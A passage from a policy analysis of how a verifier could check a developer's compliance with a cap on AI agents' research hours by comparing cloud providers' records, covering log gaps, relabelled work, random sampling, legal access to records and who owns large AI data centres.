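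The verifier can ask the developer to explain every rented machine missing from the developer's list, even if it allows some difference in the hours of activity. Machines can be counted exactly, but hours are harder to measure. The IAEA makes a similar distinction for nuclear material. It expects the recorded and physical inventories to match exactly at a facility that handles countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, but not at one that processes powders and liquids.

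### Small gaps that repeat

With a tolerance of 1.32 million hours, a developer that hid 0.9 million every month would usually avoid an alarm. Over a year it would hide 10.8 million, as much as its agents may use openly in one month. Adding up the monthly gaps makes the hidden work easier to detect, because honest errors partly cancel while hidden work accumulates. After four months, the hidden work would total 3.6 million hours, about 2.7 times the accumulated error's standard deviation of 1.32 million, compared with 1.4 times after one month.

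The IAEA calls this kind of sum a cumulative shipper/receiver difference. US regulations in eCFR require operators that handle strategic nuclear material, such as plutonium, to look for patterns of losses or gains in a series of tests. A pattern does not prove theft, because a meter that always reads slightly high would also produce a gap in the same direction every month. The verifier should therefore check the instruments before accusing the developer.

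### Relating the gap to the limit

How much a gap matters also depends on how close the developer is to the limit. The developer in the example declared 8.0 million hours of agents' research. Even if all 1.5 million missing hours were agents' research, the total would be 9.5 million, below the limit of 10.8 million. If the developer had declared 10.0 million, the missing hours could have put it over the limit.

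A verifier could therefore count every unexplained hour as agents' research until the developer showed otherwise. The developer would have a reason to keep good logs, and the verifier would not have to prove bad faith. But honest developers with poor logs would lose part of their allowance. The policy would also protect only against undeclared work, since it assumes the developer put the declared hours in the right categories.

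*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes another way that honest developers could lose out. A verifier who distrusts the logged hours might calculate how much computing each declared job needed and assume that the developer ran it efficiently. Suppose the developer's training reached 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, but the verifier thought 40 per cent was achievable. The verifier would accept only 30 million of the 40 million training hours and treat the other 10 million as unexplained. The paper suggests basing the assumed efficiency on what similar systems have achieved, rather than greatly overestimating it, and helping developers reach that efficiency, possibly with compensation. It acknowledges that this help would transfer technology, which rival states may not want.

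### Work with the wrong label

Now suppose the developer relabels 5 million hours of agents' research as customer service. Agents used 13.0 million hours, 2.2 million over the limit, and customers used 9.0 million. The developer still declares 8.0 million for agents and 14.0 million for customers, so its total is still 64.5 million and the gap is still 1.5 million. Matching machines to jobs doesn't reveal the relabelling either, because each relabelled job has an entry with the correct machines and times.

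The comparison therefore flags 1.5 million missing hours that could not break the limit on their own, but does not detect the 5 million misdescribed hours that did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats checking that declared uses are accurate and checking that a known cluster has no undeclared uses as separate tasks, and warns that small violations of both kinds can add up. If the developer left 1.5 million hours of agents' research out of its log and relabelled another 1.5 million, the total would be 11.0 million, which is over the limit, although neither amount would break it alone. The paper suggests a stricter threshold for each task, such as half the overall threshold. The developer's declaration is 2.8 million hours below the limit, so the threshold for each task would be 1.4 million and the gap of 1.5 million would need investigating.

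The comparison with nuclear material is weakest here because the provider's meters can't show whether an accelerator-hour was used for research, and the verifier has to look for other evidence. A receiver of nuclear material checks the element and isotope as well as the weight, so it could find out that a drum labelled as natural uranium contained enriched uranium.

A verifier could check the declared hours against the developer's sales. Suppose that one accelerator-hour of customer service normally produces 5 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that developers use for billing. The 14.0 million declared hours should then have produced about 70 trillion tokens, but the developer's invoices would cover only 45 trillion. The verifier could check the invoices with customers and against the sales records of cloud companies that resell the developer's models. The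 developer might attribute the shortfall to free users, who receive no invoices, or to machines it kept ready for busy periods. The verifier could test these explanations by comparing the number of invoiced tokens per declared hour with the number before the limit took effect. If it had suddenly fallen by 36 per cent, the developer would need a good explanation.

The verifier could also inspect a random sample of the hours labelled as customer service and trace the requests back to customers. In the example, 5.0 million of the 14.0 million hours have a false label, or about 36 per cent. If an inspection always revealed a false label, ten random inspections would find at least one in almost 99 per cent of cases:

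1 − (9.0 / 14.0)¹⁰ ≈ 0.988

If the developer disguised the jobs well enough to pass half of the inspections, the figure would fall to 86 per cent. Sampling is therefore a strong check on large-scale relabelling, even when individual inspections are unreliable. It would be less effective against a developer that relabelled a small share of its hours.

The developer must not be able to choose the sample or know it in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the developer give the verifier hashes of its usage data and that the verifier pick some at random. The developer then has to store only the matching data for later analysis. This limits how much private customer data the developer has to keep, although a person or a program still has to examine the sample.

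Staff are another source of information, and different people are likely to know about each kind of violation. According to the paper, the people who manage a cluster might know about undeclared work on it. The paper's list of people likely to know about a false description of declared work includes the project's researchers, the officials who ordered the deception and any engineers who built the disguise, but not the cluster's managers. A verifier that suspects relabelling should therefore focus its interviews on the developer's own staff.

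### Dividing work among several providers

Suppose the developer rents 100,000 accelerators from one provider, 50,000 from another and 30,000 from a third. It now has 129.6 million accelerator-hours a month, and its agents may use 15 per cent of them, or 19.4 million. No single provider can tell whether the developer has kept to this limit. If the agents did all their research at the smallest provider and used 12 million hours, they would take up 56 per cent of the rented hours there but only 9 per cent of the total. A verifier who saw only that provider's cluster might suspect a breach, while one who saw only the largest provider's would find no agents' research.

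A developer could also use work at one provider to explain a gap at another. To cover 1.5 million hours of hidden research at the largest provider, it could copy the log entries for customer service that really ran at the second provider and attach them to the largest provider's machines. Each provider's records would match the log for its own cluster. The verifier would notice the copying only by combining the logs and finding the same work in both. US nuclear regulations require plants to make sure that an inventory lists every item exactly once, and a verifier could apply the same rule to jobs.

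Combining the records also makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose each provider's accelerators are active for the same share of the month as in the first example, and the developer hides 1.5 per cent of the active hours at each. All three gaps would usually fall within a 2 per cent tolerance. The hidden work would total about 1.8 million hours. If the measurement errors at the three providers were independent, they would partly cancel, and the combined standard deviation would be 0.76 million hours. The combined gap would be 2.3 standard deviations from zero, enough to trigger an investigation. This advantage would shrink if the same fault in the developer's logging software affected all three clusters.

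Heim and colleagues compare dividing a training run among providers to "structuring", in which money launderers break a large transaction into small ones to avoid an automatic report. They propose that providers exchange information in a way that protects customers' privacy. They acknowledge that the information is commercially sensitive and that sharing it might conflict with competition law. The verifier could reduce these problems by collecting each provider's records separately and combining them itself, so that no provider saw a competitor's data.

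Heim and colleagues also argue that the number of providers limits this kind of evasion. Each new generation of frontier models generally needs about ten times as much training computation as the last. If a reporting threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part of the next training run below it, and few providers have that much capacity. This is a good argument for large training runs but does not apply to agents' research, because a developer could easily divide thousands of small experiments that exchange little data among providers.

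Even three complete sets of records would not reveal a fourth provider. A developer might rent from that provider through a subsidiary or shell company, so the verifier also needs providers to establish who their customers really are.

### When the records disagree

Suppose the investigation explains most of the gap in the single-cluster example. The developer finds 0.9 million hours of jobs that crashed before its scheduler saved their entries, and the provider finds 0.2 million hours of tests that its technicians did not record. That leaves 0.4 million hours unexplained. The provider believes the developer ran undeclared jobs, while the developer believes the provider's meters counted faulty machines as active.

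*A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) examines this kind of dispute and points out that divided management makes it hard to find a fault and assign blame for it. The provider does not know what the customer's software is supposed to do, and the customer can reach the machines only remotely. Each naturally suspects the other, and neither has evidence that would convince a judge. Split control gives a verifier two sets of records, but it can also prevent the verifier from establishing which set is wrong.

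Haeberlen proposed that cloud systems include a function called AUDIT. It would take an agreement between the two firms, the service the customer is running, and a start and end time. It would report either that the service had complied with the agreement during that period or that it had not, with evidence. Haeberlen wanted the function to have at least three properties:

- **Completeness.** If someone violates the agreement, the audit eventually reports it and produces evidence.
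- **Accuracy.** If nobody violates the agreement, the audit does not report a violation.
- **Verifiability.** A third party can check the evidence independently, even if it trusts neither the customer nor the provider.

He considered accuracy essential because a reported fault could have serious legal and financial consequences, and he doubted that providers would accept a system that might blame them for something that had not happened. Completeness could be less strict, with the system catching each violation with high probability rather than certainty, as long as neither party could influence which ones it caught.

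Comparing total hours does not meet these standards. It is not accurate, because with a 1 per cent tolerance it would flag an honest developer in 16 per cent of months, and it is not complete, because it never detects relabelling. A gap between the two totals is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation. Proof would require evidence that a third party could check, such as a sampled job whose code and requests contradict its label.

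Haeberlen suggested obtaining such evidence by replaying the work. The provider's software would record every input to a virtual machine, and an auditor would feed the same inputs to a copy and check that it behaved the same way. Repeating everything would require a second cloud, so the auditor would test only random segments. In an earlier experiment, logging a web server's inputs produced 1.4 gigabytes of data a day and slowed the server by less than 5 per cent. This method probably would not transfer easily to a frontier cluster, where the commands that the customer's driver sends to the accelerators do not pass through the hypervisor.

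AI calculations can also give slightly different results when repeated, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that developers could make inference exactly repeatable with fairly simple changes, such as recording the random numbers and using whole-number arithmetic. A verifier could then confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer, but would still need other evidence to tell whether a customer or a research agent had asked the question.

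### Fixing the records before a dispute

A dispute is easier to settle if neither firm can change its records after the dispute begins. Haeberlen proposed regularly adding a certificate from a timestamping service to the log, for example once a second, with the service controlled by neither the customer nor the provider. The provider and the developer could use such a service to date daily proofs like those that Zawoad and colleagues designed. This would commit each firm to its version of the log without revealing the contents to the other.

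The commitments would also stop the developer from waiting for the provider's figures and then adding enough false customer usage to its log to close the gap. But the developer could still write a false log that matched from the start, because it can measure its own machines and predict the provider's total quite accurately. The certificates would give the two logs a common clock, making it easier to line up the start and end of the month.

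Early commitments matter more for computing than for nuclear material. A plant that disagrees with its supplier about a drum can usually measure it again, but an accelerator-hour can't be measured after it has passed, so the firms can resolve a dispute only with the details they kept at the time. One way to resolve a significant difference, according to the NRC guidance, is a procedure acceptable to both shipper and receiver. Some plants use the shipper's figure when the difference is small, while others always use their own. A provider and a developer could agree in advance which record to use when neither can explain the difference.

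Haeberlen acknowledged three unsolved problems with his proposal. He did not know how to audit some promises, such as a promise to keep data confidential, without very demanding monitoring. Some users connect to a cloud service without keeping tamper-evident logs, which leaves gaps in the evidence. And nobody had shown that a realistic service could store, transfer and replay its logs with acceptable overhead. All three problems would be harder on a frontier developer's cluster, because its models are secret, it has many customers and its logs are large.

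The verifier may therefore have to decide how to respond to the remaining 0.4 million hours without knowing whose records are right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a series of increasingly burdensome responses. The verifier could first ask for clarification, which some arms-control experts recommend handling through a permanent commission of both sides. It could then investigate more closely, for instance by sampling more jobs or interviewing more staff, and later use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that the developer switch off some machines during the investigation. It could also impose a partial penalty, to discourage developers from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. A gap of 0.4 million hours, or 0.6 per cent of active hours, would justify little more than a request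 for clarification, unless similar gaps appeared every month.

To help assign blame, the paper suggests requiring providers to report violations on their machines. The verifier could then suspect the customer if a violation was reported, and the provider as well if it failed to report one it should have noticed. Suspecting the provider is reasonable when 20,000 machines are missing from the developer's list, since the provider knows who rented them. It would be unfair when the developer has relabelled its agents' research, because even an honest provider might have no way of noticing.

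## Whether a verifier can obtain the provider's records

Premise 5 is that the verifier can obtain the provider's records. In September, a verifier might begin to doubt what a developer declared for March and ask the provider for that month's machine list, billed hours, power readings and traffic counts. The provider may never have recorded some of these, or may have deleted them since. It may have promised the developer not to hand them over, or may hold them in a form that only the developer can decrypt. A law that compels disclosure would override the promise, but it would not restore missing records or enable the provider to decrypt the others.

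### Why a record may be out of reach

Cloud providers record what they need for their own business. In *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article on the civil-liberties risks of regulating AI through cloud companies, Lu (2025) finds no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train. A verifier that wants two power readings a second, the minimum for the site-level method of detecting training, may therefore be asking for data the provider has never kept. The readings would take little storage. Two a second for each of 100,000 accelerators, at four bytes each, come to about 2 terabytes a month, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. But the verifier has to request them before the month it wants to check, so that the provider records them.

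Providers can also lose records they meant to keep. In October 2024, Microsoft told customers that a fault in its internal monitoring software had left the logs of some services incomplete between 2 and 19 September. These included sign-in records, which customers use to find intruders. Microsoft said that a security incident had not caused the fault. If a provider's power or traffic readings had a similar gap, the verifier could not tell from the gap alone whether it was accidental or deliberate. A provider would be easier to believe if it reported every gap immediately, before anyone knew which month the verifier would examine.

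Providers also delete records on a schedule. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of customers' commands, covers only the last 90 days unless the customer has arranged to save a copy. By default, Google Cloud keeps its log of administrators' actions for 400 days and most other log entries for 30. These periods apply to logs that customers can read, and providers publish much less about how long they keep internal power and traffic readings. Billing records last longer because tax and accounting rules require companies to keep them for years.

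Even if a record survives, the provider may have promised not to share it. Lu compares the terms of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon discloses customers' content only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft responds only to valid legal process, such as a subpoena, and by default denies its own staff access to customer data. Google's terms are less explicit, and allow it to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services.

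These promises mainly protect content, such as code and datasets, and a total of hours is not content. For records other than content, the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that sell computing to the public from volunteering customers' records to a US government agency, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. An agency can still compel disclosure through legal process. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. A provider with a financial interest in a developer may use the present uncertainty as an excuse not to report.

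Finally, the provider may be unable to read what it holds. All three companies offer confidential computing and let customers keep their own encryption keys. Microsoft says it builds no back doors into its products and gives no government its encryption keys. If the developer had encrypted its job log with its own key and saved it on rented storage, a court order to the provider would produce only unreadable data. Lu concludes that providers may be technically unable to report details of a training run unless the government makes them build new decryption tools.

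A regulator with legal powers can get some records. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, and asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. US agents and Singapore police also made on-site checks. But NVIDIA is a chip supplier, so its records probably contain more about what Megaspeed bought than about what Megaspeed's customers ran. At least four months passed before the department made its request, long enough for a log kept for 90 days to be deleted.

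### Customer identification, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify their largest AI customers. That December, their comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan 2023), applied the idea to export controls. Providers would verify the identity of any customer whose use passed a high threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations, and would refuse to supply computing above that threshold to organisations on the US list of restricted entities. Every six months, they would also tell the department how much computing customers in each region had contracted for.

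Heim and Egan opposed banning whole countries from renting chips. An exporter cannot recall a chip after selling it, but a provider can cut off a rented one at any time, so the government could wait for evidence of danger. They also wanted providers to share the names of customers approaching the threshold, in case someone was dividing a large job among several companies. To limit what competitors learned about each other, they suggested *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

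In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rules would also require foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers.

The Commerce Department issued its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. According to Lu, a provider's report to the department would have included the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The provider would have had to report runs it knew about, but not to search for them. The rule also depended on whether a model could aid malicious cyber activity, and it left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how that would be judged.

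Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have revealed little about an American developer's AI research, because it covered only foreign customers. The executive order required domestic developers to report to the government themselves, and a verifier wants the provider's records to check such reports. The rule was also designed to detect single large training runs, so it would have missed small experiments run by agents.

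President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal. In May, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the outgoing administration had published in January.

### The Shenzhen University purchase

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese institutions were using US cloud services to access chips that exporters could not ship to China. Its journalists had read more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. According to one document, Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to NVIDIA's A100 and H100 accelerators. The university bought the service through a Chinese intermediary.

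The purchase did not break the export rules of the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity because the seller ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this advice. Amazon would have had a billing record for the account, although the customer named on it may have been the intermediary. No export regulator had a duty to read that record. The journalists found the purchase only because the university had published a tender, which a private company would not have had to do.

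The rule proposed in 2024 would not have exposed the purchase either. Even at a low assumed price of $2 an accelerator-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 accelerator-hours. Heim and colleagues' example of a run large enough to report used about 130 million, more than 9,000 times as many. The case is a warning against giving a verifier of AI research only a right to ask for records, because the verifier will not ask about a month it has no reason to suspect. An agreement would therefore need to provide for regular examinations of the provider's records, or at least random ones.

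### Remote access rules in late 2026

By November 2026, the US had partly closed the gap that allowed the Shenzhen purchase. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China already required buyers to run customer checks to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a much broader rule, took effect on 19 November. It applies to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

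Anyone who knowingly exports advanced chips to such a data centre now needs a licence. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that were already serving them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

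The rule creates records mainly by putting pressure on exporters. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before selling, so the data centre risks losing its supply of chips.

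The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US parent are exempt if their supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type and number of chips.

The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the bill had passed the House but not the Senate. If a court found that BIS could not regulate computing services without the act, the customer checks might lose much of their force.

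EU export controls still apply to shipments. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a revised list, in force from 20 November 2026, that extends export licensing to less powerful data-centre chips. National authorities grant the licences. The list covers goods, software and technology, and the update adds no requirement for companies that rent out chips to check their customers.

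| Measure | Records | Who could see them | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Egan's proposal (2023) | Identity of customers above 10²⁶ operations; computing contracted by region | Provider; Commerce Department for regional totals | Partly taken up in Executive Order 14110 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Large training runs by foreign customers | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
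| Proposed rule (2024) | Existence of the run, customer's identity, payment and contact details | Commerce Department | Never in force |
| BIS remote-access rule (2026) | Checks on data centres' customers and owners; monthly reports on some chip sales | Exporter for the checks; BIS for the reports | In force, with doubts about its legal basis |
| EU control list (2026) | Export licences for chips | National authorities | In force |

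None of these measures gives a verifier the monthly accelerator-hours of an American or European developer. The US rule of November 2026 comes closest in method, because it requires companies to keep customer records for a regulator and sets deadlines for reports. But it establishes who has access to how much capacity, while a cap on agents' research concerns what a known customer does with that capacity.

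### Whether reporting would be a search

If Congress required providers to report on their customers' computing, developers could object under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies against unreasonable government searches. The amendment does not restrict a private company that examines its own customers' files. But Lu worries that a provider could become a *government agent*, a private party that searches mainly on the government's behalf, and would then be subject to the amendment's limits.

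The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company conducting a search is acting as a government agent. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled it to act, or whether the two cooperated, and any one of these is enough. Most of the cases involve child abuse imagery, which online platforms must report if they find it but need not look for. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google had not been a government agent when it compared customers' files with the hashes of known images, because no statute had compelled the comparison.

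Lu infers that the proposed rule of 2024 would not have turned providers into government agents, since they would have had to report only what they already knew. A duty to inspect training data or other details of a model would be different, because providers do not publicly do this now and could hardly claim an independent business reason for starting. They could point to their acceptable use policies, which ban some malicious uses, but those policies do not limit AI research.

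It is also unclear whether officials could read a job's code without a warrant if a provider's classifier had flagged the job as undeclared training but no employee had read the code. When a company has already searched something, the government may look at it without a warrant, but only as far as the company did. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials go beyond the company's search when they open files that a program flagged and no employee opened. Two have held that they do, and two have held that they do not.

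A verifier's access depends largely on how courts treat records that a company holds about its customers. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. A cloud provider's records of billed hours and payment details closely resemble these. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for a long record of a mobile phone's location, even though the phone company held it, because the data revealed so much about a person's life.

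Lu argues that the doctrine may weaken customers' claims over usage figures, but not over encrypted content, because encrypting data is like locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to translating a text, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud. Power readings fall between usage figures and encrypted content, because they are not content but can reveal what kind of job is running. A developer might cite *Carpenter* to oppose the collection of these readings, though a company has a weaker privacy claim over its cluster than a person has over their movements.

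The provider also has constitutional rights. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law on cloud records would probably need to give providers a similar chance for review. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would be compelled speech under the First Amendment. Requiring providers to report objective figures such as processing power or training time would probably be lawful, but requiring them to make subjective assessments might not be. Deciding whether a job was AI research is closer to a subjective assessment.

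Heim and Egan answer the privacy objection by arguing that providers already collect usage figures for billing, so their scheme requires no privacy trade-off. They add that its high threshold would exclude most customers. This is persuasive for the list of machines, the hours and the site's power, since only a handful of companies rent frontier clusters and the figures contain nobody's messages. The argument would also hold for a limit on agents' research if the threshold applied to each customer's total use instead of to single jobs. Small experiments would then count, and small customers would still be exempt.

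It does not cover the inspections that catch relabelled work. Those inspections sample customers' requests, which may contain the words of members of the public. The records the government could obtain most safely can therefore reveal missing machines, but not a false claim about what machines were used for. To check that claim, the verifier would do better to get the sample from the developer, with its agreement and with personal details removed, than to make the provider collect it.

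### A verifier without a subpoena

An inspectorate from a rival state, or a treaty body, cannot ask an American court to order Amazon to hand over its records. The Stored Communications Act bans providers from volunteering customer records to federal, state and local agencies in the US, but it does not stop them from giving a foreign government figures that include no customer content. Nothing obliges a provider to do so, however. Its contract with the developer may forbid it, and the US government may want to keep the size and use of American clusters secret. Three arrangements could give such a verifier access.

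Under direct reporting, the provider would send the verifier a monthly statement, much as suppliers now send one to BIS. The statement might list the machines, their rented and active hours, and any repairs. The verifier would get first-hand figures and could reconcile them itself. It would also learn how fast a rival's capacity was growing and where the machines were, which the rival's government is unlikely to accept. If the reports went through that government first, the verifier would receive only what the government chose to pass on.

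A trusted auditor could read both firms' records and send the verifier only a summary. For example, the auditor might report that agents' research stayed below the limit even if every unexplained hour counted towards it. The verifier would not see the developer's projects or customers, but it would have to trust the auditor's corrections for repairs and crashed jobs and its judgment of how large a gap between the records is acceptable. If the auditor reported only "compliant", the verifier would miss small gaps that recur every month, so the summary should also give the size and direction of each month's gap. The two sides could appoint the auditor jointly, or each could place its own staff on the audit team.

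The developer could also consent to disclosure in the rental contract. Because the secrets at stake are the developer's, its consent removes most of the privacy objection and meets the exception in the Stored Communications Act. Lu notes that whether accepting a provider's terms counts as voluntary consent depends on how specific and clear the terms are. A general sentence about complying with the law would be weak, but frontier developers negotiate contracts worth billions of dollars and could agree to a detailed clause. It might list the records, require the provider to keep them for two years and report any gap within a day, and name the auditor who may read them.

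This clause would also address records that the provider never kept or has deleted, which a subpoena cannot recover. The developer could promise in the same document to decrypt its job log when the auditor asks. Sellers in this industry already attach conditions to their deals. NVIDIA has said it will not sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit.

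The main weakness of a contract is that the provider and the developer could change it. The verifier would need to be a party to the clause, or at least have a right to be told of any amendment and a way to enforce it, such as international arbitration. A developer could also avoid the clause by renting from a provider that doesn't ask for it, unless the states in the agreement required every provider above a certain size to include it. And no contract would protect the verifier if the provider's government ordered the provider to break it.

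Direct reporting suits a domestic regulator, which can punish a provider that fails to report. A foreign verifier would do better with a consent clause and a jointly appointed auditor, because the clause ensures that the records exist and the auditor limits what the rival learns from them. The clause would have to apply to contracts already in force. Anthropic's commitments to its three cloud providers run for up to ten years, so Anthropic and each provider would have to agree to amend them unless a law imposed new terms.

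## Clusters that developers own

Premise 6 is that enough frontier computing runs on rented clusters for the method to matter. When a developer owns its cluster, one company keeps the machine list, the power readings and the job log, and comparing them shows only whether that company's records agree. But ownership is a matter of degree, since a developer can control its chips while other firms own the building, finance the hardware or repair the machines.

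### Who owns and runs the largest sites

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits. It measures them in *H100 equivalents*, the number of NVIDIA H100 accelerators with the same peak speed. The table uses Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates for the five largest sites and its earlier timeline for Colossus 1, Pryor and Zhangbei.

The timeline lists each site's hardware owner and user, but not who runs the software, so the fifth column assumes that each user runs its own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, confirms this for Anthropic, reporting that the company built a "proprietary orchestration layer" to decide which work runs on which cloud's chips. The table also assumes that the hardware's owner runs the site unless another source names someone else. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas,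 the industry directory Data Center Map lists Crusoe as the operator. The River Bend entry comes from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting.

| Developer | Site | Hardware owner | Site operator | Who runs the AI software | H100 equivalents and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Crusoe | OpenAI | 1,019,000 (Nov 2026) |
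| OpenAI and Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | 769,000 (Nov 2026) |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 (Nov 2026) |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | River Bend, Louisiana | Anthropic controls the chips, probably under lease | A partner; Hut 8 developed the site | Anthropic | About 245 megawatts, due in 2027 |
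| Google DeepMind | Pryor (North) | Google | Google | Google DeepMind | 310,000 (May 2026) |
| Meta | Prometheus | Meta | Meta | Meta | 770,000 (Nov 2026) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor | 1,475,000 (Nov 2026) |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei | Alibaba | Alibaba | Alibaba | 130,000 (Jan 2026) |

There is little evidence on Chinese developers. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is the only one in China on the timeline, and it may also serve outside customers because Alibaba is a cloud company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025.

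### How much frontier computing is rented

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their combined 2.93 million, about 48 per cent of the total, is a rough measure of how much of this computing runs on hardware that one company owns and another uses.

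At their extremes, the published ranges put the rented share between 30 and 64 per cent, though all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Meta also rents some computing from Google and CoreWeave, which would raise the share a little.

The five largest sites of November 2026 together have about 4.85 million H100 equivalents. Abilene and New Carlisle have 38 per cent of that capacity, and each serves a developer that does not own the hardware. Prometheus, with 16 per cent, serves only its owner. The other 46 per cent is at Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta, where the owner shares the site with a customer, and outsiders do not know how the two divide the capacity.

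SpaceXAI, once the main example of an AI company that owned its computing, now rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic were also expanding their computing faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expected this to continue in 2026. Both developments put more frontier work on computers that one company owns and another uses.

Anthropic is preparing to rent less from clouds. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, it will put chips it controls into data centres built to its specifications. Forlini reports that the company began signing leases and purchase commitments for the programme around the end of September 2026, and that its rent over five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic told investors that the programme would "represent a growing share" of its spending on computing. OpenAI intends to buy Google's AI chips, according to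 a source quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, and plans to start using chips of its own design. Neither plan determines who will run the machines.

Sites such as River Bend open in 2027 at the earliest, so the share of computing power that developers rent probably grew in 2026 and could start to shrink within a year or two. An agreement that took several years to negotiate might arrive after the period when the method works best.

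The five developers also probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest belongs to companies that already keep records of who uses their machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All of them except Meta run clouds.

### What "owned" can mean

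A provider's record is independent evidence to the extent that the developer did not produce it, does not control it, and does not share the provider's interests. These three tests give different results for four arrangements that news reports often call ownership.

Meta comes close to *full ownership* of Prometheus. Its staff run the meters, the machine list and the job scheduler, so the records fail all three tests. Outside investors do not necessarily change this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that joint ventures or special companies set up for a project own part of some SpaceXAI data centres and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Such an investor receives financial accounts, but it would have power readings or a machine list only if its contract required them.

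The developer may instead rent its site from a landlord. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund new US sites that Anthropic rents. In Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres. The partners will keep their own electricity readings and entry logs, which Anthropic cannot alter. The landlord's interests are less separate from the developer's, because one tenant may provide all the income from a building that would be hard to let to anyone else. A fixed rent also gives the landlord no reason to count accelerator-hours.

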